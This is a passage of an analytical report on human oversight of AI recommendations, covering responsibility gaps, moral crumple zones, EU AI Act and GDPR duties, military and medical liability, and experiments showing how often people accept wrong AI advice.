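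This model doesn't fit most operators well. A hospital's system applies the hospital's priorities, so a doctor can agree that those priorities call for sedation and still reject them. The charitable user also has weeks to reflect, while a doctor or soldier may not. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that designers could bar the software from advising on killing, at least until it can recognise the rare justified exceptions. That would rule out advice on military strikes, which are the clearest cases of harmful recommendations.

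### The responsibility gap

If an operator follows a harmful recommendation and someone is wrongly killed, it may be unclear who should answer for the death. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a *responsibility gap* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004, arguing that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does, but that a machine that learns in use may act in ways neither its maker nor its user could predict. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame programmers who could not foresee the crime or a commander who did not order it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon.

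Having a person make the final decision on an AI system's advice helps avoid a responsibility gap only if that person could have decided well.

Some writers argue that even autonomous weapons need not create a responsibility gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to prevent one. In Roorda's view, commanders who follow the procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is culpable for that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can reliably judge where a weapon will behave as intended. Commanders would need to know, for instance, whether the weapon can comply with the law on a particular battlefield and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

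Other writers would fill the gap by holding more people responsible. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro proposes extending the military's distinction between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who ignored a known failure mode would then bear more responsibility than one who followed the protocols in good faith.

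This probably deals with most cases, including one that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a gap. In their example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, who overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Whoever sent out untrained commanders looks negligent. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. The victims can still receive compensation, because strict liability does not depend on fault.

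### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, the operator is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls the operator a *moral crumple zone* because blaming them protects the technology, even though they had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators had to infer it from stayed full throughout. Managers had also let problems with a clogged pipe continue for weeks.

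Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but it is a mistake to stop the inquiry there. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so we can't tell from them how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. But deployers have a clear incentive to shift blame, since they can add a person to approve outputs quite cheaply and blame that person later. A column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, warns that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it, presumably because everyone else relies on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

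### Meaningful human control, with ten seconds to decide

Campaigners and many governments want weapons to remain under *meaningful human control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for it. One of them, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts those reasons depend on. One test is whether the system would detect children if they were at the target, and whether the attack would then stop. An image classifier that used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies did well on its pictures, but it fails this kind of test because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

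*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose an operator has ten seconds to approve a strike on a white van, and her only information is a screen showing the van's position and the words "hostile, 94%". If there are children in the van and the sensors miss them, the screen looks the same, and she approves the strike just as she would if the van held no children. If the sensors do detect the children, the software can cancel the strike without her, so she adds nothing to tracking in either case.

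Tracing may work better, because the operator can acquire the necessary understanding before the ten seconds begin. She may have trained for months and know both when the 94% is unreliable and that she will have to answer for the strike. Her commander could also meet the condition. But if she has learned only which button to press, the commander overestimates the system, and its programmers consider the strikes someone else's business, nobody meets the condition.

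Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. This operator satisfies that demand, yet her approval adds almost no control. She could apply a rule fixed in advance, such as refusing any strike near a school, but so could the software. Santoro concludes that people should settle the acceptable risks when they design a system, and that operators should watch for drift across many outputs rather than second-guess individual ones. If a situation is too novel for the model, he argues, a stressed person with no more information will not do better. His argument is more persuasive about identifying the van than about deciding whether to fire. A person who sees that nobody knows enough can still hold fire, while a system will do so only if its designers gave it that option.

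The deployer may have chosen the ten-second limit. According to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Stanislav Petrov had 30 minutes to assess the false missile warning of 1983, and he understood the limits of the warning system.

### Blame for complying, overriding or staying in the post

Suppose the operator complies and the strike kills children. Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments may imply that nobody is to blame, while Elish's gives a reason to examine the designers and managers before blaming her. On Sliwa's view, deferring was not wrong if she had good reason to think the system reliable on this question, but it was wrong if she deferred mainly to have something else to blame. Hills would deny her moral credit for complying even if the strike had been right. She deserves little blame for approving the strike if she could not have known about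 the children, but a doctor who has an hour to spare and a patient who can talk has much less excuse for approving a harmful recommendation.

Approving outputs by habit does not excuse an operator either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the result. The same goes for an operator who freely adopts a policy of approving everything, even if working with automation has weakened her sense of responsibility.

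If she instead overrides a correct recommendation and people die as a result, the responsibility gap is much smaller because the choice was hers. Sliwa's argument is the harshest here, since it implies that people are to blame when they reject advice they believe to be reliable. Hills's view implies less blame for an operator who tried to act on the reasons and got them wrong, though the operator gets no credit for understanding she did not have. On Santoro's scale, a refusal after a reasonable check would be a mistake, and a careless one would be negligence. If the evidence for the strike was weak, the threshold formula may still support her refusal, even though the target turned out to be hostile.

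Staying in a post where real review is impossible is a different issue, because the operator can see the problem in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe van den Hoven's example of a pilot, who should check before taking over that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and later can't avoid a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. Similarly, an operator who stays in the post knowing that ten seconds is too short can't keep using the time limit as an excuse for each strike.

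How much blame an operator deserves depends on what she could find out and what she could do about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must make it feasible for operators to check the system, so a provider that hides the error rate shares the blame. The deployer may deserve more blame than the operator. In one thought experiment, a captain tells a man to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who created the dilemma.

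An operator might also stay because a less careful person would take over. This is a good reason if she can still catch some errors or get the system reviewed, but a weak one if she can only approve what the system recommends. In either case, the legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders may override it. If she has reported the ten-second time limit and nothing has changed, she has had much longer than ten seconds to decide whether to keep approving strikes.

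## What law and official rules require of operators

An operator who keeps approving strikes she can't review may deserve blame, but whether she breaks the law depends largely on her job. The EU's AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and gives operators powers. The laws of war and of medical negligence bind the person who acts, even when an AI system recommended the action.

### The operator's powers under the EU AI Act

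The AI Act applies its main oversight rules only to "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, describes two groups of these systems. Annex III lists areas of use such as policing, migration, employment and essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which would include most prescribing software that counts as a medical device. Child protection is not a listed area, so a scoring system that recommends removing a child from home would have to qualify as high-risk under another heading.

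The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret outputs and remain aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any situation, and to halt the system "in a safe state". The safe state matters for a device like an automatic morphine pump, because switching it off abruptly could leave a patient in severe pain.

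Article 14 doesn't require the doctor to use any of these powers, and it gives no rule for when to reject the 50 mg dose. A doctor could be aware of automation bias and still approve every dose. The powers also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers can argue about how much control a given system needs.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. "Separately" seems to mean what the EDPS calls a parallel check, in which neither person knows the other's answer. The two checks are still not fully independent, since a suspect's lookalike could fool both people.

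The two-person rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. Even then, a separate rule bars police who search recorded footage from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone.

### What deployers must do when a risk appears

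The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the operator's employer, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Forbidding overrides, as some managers did in the Polish employment offices, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

A deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, without undue delay. Having "reason to consider" this requires less than proof. On the ward, a random audit that found one wrong high-dose recommendation raised the chance of a fault from 2% to 17%, which might already be enough. But the duty falls on the hospital, and Article 26 doesn't specify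 how a doctor's doubts should reach the people who can suspend the system. EU whistleblower law protects operators who report breaches of the Act, but a wrong output is not necessarily a breach, and an operator who only overrides one gets no special protection.

After a serious incident, the deployer must also tell the provider immediately, and the provider must report it to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's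 note on the Commission's draft guidance, says the deployer can treat the provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

An incident counts as serious under the Act only if it leads to harm. If the doctor catches the 50 mg, nobody has to file an incident report, although people may learn as much about the software from the near miss as from a death. The hospital might still have to act under the suspension rule. Medical devices are an exception because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own reporting system, which also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious injury.

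### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. Both were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
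| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers | 2 August 2026, though probably without effect yet |
| Oversight, suspension and notice (Articles 14 and 26), Annex III systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, Annex I systems | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems meant for public authorities | Providers and deployers | By 2 August 2030 |

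It is doubtful that providers have to report incidents under Article 73 of the Act yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only after its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. A private hospital could therefore use an old prescribing system after 2028 without these duties ever applying to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

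### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

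Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, deployers cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the agency had arrived at it. SCHUFA gave the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

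The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Operators in other fields are often in the lender's position. For example, a caseworker who signs an order to remove a child may not know why the system gave a high score.

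By the same reasoning, if an office removes nearly every child who scores above a threshold, the score may count as the decision even though a caseworker signs each order. The court set no percentage and left open how to treat staff who check every case properly and still nearly always agree with the score. The ruling gives deployers a reason to tolerate overrides, since regular departures from the score are good evidence that a person is deciding.

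### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reasons similarly in its 2025 guidance. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to treat the system as if it acted alone. The EDPS states that the guidance offers no legal interpretation, so a deployer doesn't break the law simply by ignoring it, but the guidance is more specific than Article 14 about what goes wrong.

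Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in a 2024 paper. Operators need a means of intervening, information good enough to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are actually trying to prevent harm. A doctor with an override button but no access to the patient's history meets the first condition but not the second. In the Basque Country, police and judges reportedly used a score for the risk of severe partner violence without enough training to interpret it, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

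The EDPS argues that operators are free to override a system only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer. A committee can also lack this freedom. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. The guidance also treats operators' intentions as partly shaped by the employer, as with Robodebt's targets for debt notices.

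Some of its advice is easy to put into practice. Training should include real examples of the system's failures, because seeing them reduces automation bias. Operators should have time to review the system's outputs, and deployers should pay for outside audits of how uncritically staff accept them. After an accident, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts, or why the procedures gave so little help, before asking why the person on duty didn't prevent it.

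### Verifying targets and refusing orders

The AI Act excludes military systems, so soldiers' duties come mainly from the laws of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol treats them as one. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, the Pentagon has told commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

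An AI recommendation does not fulfill this duty. If a drone could look at the white van in time, a commander who relies only on "Hostile, 94%" has not done everything feasible. AI can also make the duty more demanding. Once software can compare a target with a list of schools in two seconds, that comparison is feasible, and a commander will struggle to justify skipping it.

Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and it doesn't limit that rule to commanders. The operator with ten seconds therefore has to stop if she sees children, even though she may be right that her commander planned and decided the attack. She might also argue that nothing more was feasible for her. The commander's position is weaker, since a commander who chose the ten-second limit without needing to can hardly rely on it to show that checking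 was impossible.

Soldiers must also refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. They refuse any other order at their own peril, because US military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. An AI output is not an order, because a machine has no rank. An operator therefore can't claim to have been obeying orders if she follows it, and she doesn't disobey anyone merely by rejecting it.

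A commander's instruction to strike whatever the system lists is an order, and its lawfulness depends on what staff know about the list. An operator who knows that it contains civilians must refuse. But this duty covers crimes that anyone would recognise, and a label such as "hostile, 94%" doesn't reveal one. An operator who honestly mistakes the van for a military target will often have a defence. The duty to refuse therefore does little to catch errors that only a further check could reveal.

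The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. People who authorise or operate these weapons must still follow the laws of war. The directive governs weapon systems and may not cover software that only ranks targets for staff to consider. For those staff, the duty to verify probably matters more than the directive.

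### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Under negligence law, a clinician is liable if their care falls below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided and this injures the patient. The AI's advice doesn't replace this standard of care. In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen examined a doctor's liability under US law for following or rejecting an AI's advice, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

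Suppose the usual dose is 5 mg. A doctor who harms a patient by giving 50 mg is probably liable, whether the system recommended that dose or the doctor overrode its recommendation of 5 mg. A doctor who rejects a recommendation of 50 mg and gives 5 mg is probably not liable, even if the system was right and the patient spent the night in pain. The safest course for the doctor is therefore to use AI to confirm ordinary care, but unusual patients then lose much of what a better system could offer them. In the threshold formula, the law gives *H* far more weight than *B*.

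However, rejecting an AI's advice is not always legally safe. If any competent doctor would have asked about past opioid use before dismissing the recommendation, failing to ask could be negligent. Courts can also find a whole profession's habits unreasonable. In English law, a doctor can usually rely on a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, but only if it stands up to logical analysis. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in 2019 that malpractice law could eventually push doctors to defer to machines that outperform them, and they wanted the law changed to keep doctors involved. Mock-jury studies suggest that juries may not apply the current rules neatly.

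### Human review of insurance denials

An insurer's AI system can do serious harm by recommending that the insurer refuse to pay for treatment. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians to decide medical necessity and bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on that basis. Texas passed a law in 2025 that prohibits using automated systems to make adverse determinations, even in part.

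These laws restrict denials and leave insurers largely free to automate approvals. This uses scarce reviewers sensibly, since a wrongful denial can harm a patient far more than a wrongful approval harms the insurer. The Arizona law shares a weakness with Article 22 of the GDPR, because the word "solely" can allow decisions to which a human reviewer adds very little. The Arizona law also sets no minimum time for a review. A medical director who glances at the file and agrees with the software may break the law, but a regulator would have to show that the director exercised no independent judgment.

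### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often add their own biases. He argued that the rules therefore shift blame from the agency's leaders and the vendor to the operator, and legitimise flawed systems, because the agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

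Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. If studies showed that caseworkers couldn't spot the score's mistakes, the agency couldn't use caseworkers as its safeguard.

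Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires a sound system as well as human oversight. Article 14 deals particularly with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines also say that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person, whereas a lender might once have hoped to avoid the GDPR's rules that way.

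Others defend oversight for reasons besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), criticize much existing law but point out that a person can explain a decision or treat the people affected with dignity. A parent who is about to lose a child may reasonably want to talk to someone who can change the outcome, even if that person is no more accurate than the score. Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS describes, would keep human overseers but design the institution so that it does not simply trust them. His proposals include rotating overseers, having several people decide together and publishing tests of how well they perform.

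Laux's last proposal is close to Green's position, and Green seems right on this point. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to measure whether the operators in a particular hospital or police force catch its mistakes. Airport security software already tests screeners by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images to see whether they notice them, and a hospital could similarly test its doctors with fake recommendations that the software would never carry out.

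A strict version of Green's rule could also do harm if an agency had to keep using a worse process while it gathered the evidence. A fair test would compare the system with whatever it would replace, and the amount of evidence required should depend on the stakes. Testing would also help assign blame. If a hospital knew from its own trial that its doctors regularly miss some unsafe doses, it would have a hard time blaming the next miss on one doctor alone.

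## Experiments on whether people catch wrong recommendations

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant wrong advice and count how often people follow it. People resist about four-fifths of the wrong advice in some experiments and only about a fifth in others, depending largely on who they are and what other information they have.

### A robot that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a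 missile. The researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children.

The robot disagreed in a random half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants still reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill when the robot disagreed. They reversed almost no identifications when it agreed. Their initial identifications were right 72.1% of the time, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. After an objection, their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance.

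A second experiment, run online with 423 people, produced a larger effect. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

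In both experiments, people were less likely to reverse their first answer if it had been right. They were also less likely to reverse it if they had identified the target as civilian, so they resisted a robot that recommended a strike more than one that recommended against it. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, but the effect was weak compared with that of the robot's disagreement.

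The participants' decisions to switch may have been reasonable. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Switching to a more reliable partner's answer is sensible. They also couldn't check the symbol again because it had disappeared, and nobody told them after each trial who had been right.

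The only clue to the robot's reliability was how often it disagreed. Someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with an independent partner who is right 90% of the time in about a third of trials, not half. But participants who thought they were guessing would expect to disagree half the time with any partner, however accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people trust an adviser of unknown quality when they are unsure themselves than of how they weigh evidence. An operator who sees only "hostile, 94%" and has ten seconds to decide is in much the same position.

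### An AI that gets worse

Participants in a more recent experiment had much more information to judge the AI by. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants could replay each sound as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then made it progressively worse. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

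Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse. From the second block onwards, participants using the AI did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

Both can be true. For example, a doctor who would classify eight of ten sounds correctly alone might accept the AI's answer on two of those eight when the AI is wrong on all ten. The doctor then gets six right, which is six more than the AI and two fewer than the doctor would have gotten without it. In the third block, the AI was right half the time on a choice between two equally common answers, so its answers provided no information, and following them instead of their own hearing could only make participants less accurate on average.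 In the first block, participants scored below the AI's 90%, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers.

Only six participants (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes. An operator can therefore override a series of bad outputs one by one without suspecting that the system is at fault, and so never report it.

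Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers remained as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

The researchers expected answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help, but the group that did so scored no better overall. In the last block it scored 52.08%, compared with 64.58% for the group that saw the AI's answer straight away. With 24 people in each group, that gap is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that answering first makes people do worse. Still, the result makes cognitive forcing a less convincing explanation for how many unsafe doses the doctors in the sepsis experiment caught. Another possible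 explanation is that a dangerous dose is easier to recognise than a faint heart murmur.

### How far experience protects

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion rated the mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

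*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) without AI and with an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. The table shows how often readers in each experiment gave the right category, or rated a scan as unremarkable.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms: right suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false alarm from AI |
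|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected readers completely only with the brain scans. The scan figures rest on 30 readings per group, so the difference between the experiments could be partly luck. It could also reflect the kind of advice the AI gave. When an AI marks a spot on an artery, an expert can inspect that spot and dismiss it. A mammogram category is a matter of degree, and advice the reader trusts can shift their judgment by one category without their noticing.

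These are all errors of commission. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test, but such a large drop among working screeners suggests that people are reassured when the AI flags nothing.

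Wrong advice from a human expert may mislead people about as much as wrong advice from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and diagnostic accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A doctor who escalates a doubtful recommendation to a confident but mistaken colleague could therefore end up no better off.

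### Wrong answers from language models

Language models give reasons as well as recommendations, which could make their errors easier to spot or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

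Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations in the group with planted errors were still sound. Reading a wrong answer therefore probably lowered a doctor's score by more than 14 points.

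Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that the training wasn't enough but not whether it helped. In a later trial with 72 doctors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and found that a warning display raised scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own mistakes instead. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers from CORA, a system that cites medical sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

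When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. This seems to have depended largely on the citations. Doctors resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors already partly persuaded by CORA's answer might have judged its sources generously. Still, many of these doctors seem to have treated the citations as an independent check, even though CORA had selected them.

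Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. For an operator, that admission is often the first step towards escalation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) reports that when people relied on flawed AI answers, their willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44% to 3% and their accuracy from 27% to 9%, while their confidence more than doubled.

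### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments full of wrong advice will make AI look harmful, so to judge what a human operator adds overall, we also need cases in which the advice was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

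On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

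The heart-sound experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Participants were more accurate alone than the failing AI, but using it still made them less accurate. Two differences may explain this. First, an AI that is right 73% of the time can help with a two-way choice, but one that is right half the time or less can't. Second, the participants had heard that their AI was 96% accurate. Being better than the system may help operators only if they know they are better, which is hard to notice when the system works well at first and then breaks down.

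The pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so human involvement probably lowers average accuracy more often now. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on complex diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors did somewhat better in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026). AI improved their diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, although they still did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

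Like the studies of risk-tool overrides, these experiments generally count errors without considering how serious each one is, so a lower average doesn't settle whether to remove the operator.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from 10 datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrests. People stuck to their first answers 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and accepted its correction only 34% of the time when it was right. They mostly kept their answers, whereas participants in Holbrook's drone experiments mostly gave way. Confidence probably explains much of the contrast. In the drone experiments, those who stood by their answers had started out more confident (about 66 out of 100) than those who switched (about 50).

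In both groups, people struggled to tell good advice from bad. People in the 10 datasets changed their answers 34% of the time when they should have and 20% of the time when they shouldn't have, a gap of only 14 percentage points. Participants in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had the same difficulty. They followed the AI when it was right or rejected it when it was wrong in 61.8% of trials with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. They would have reached 75% by following the AI every time. The richer displays made people follow the AI more often, but did not make them better at recognising its mistakes.

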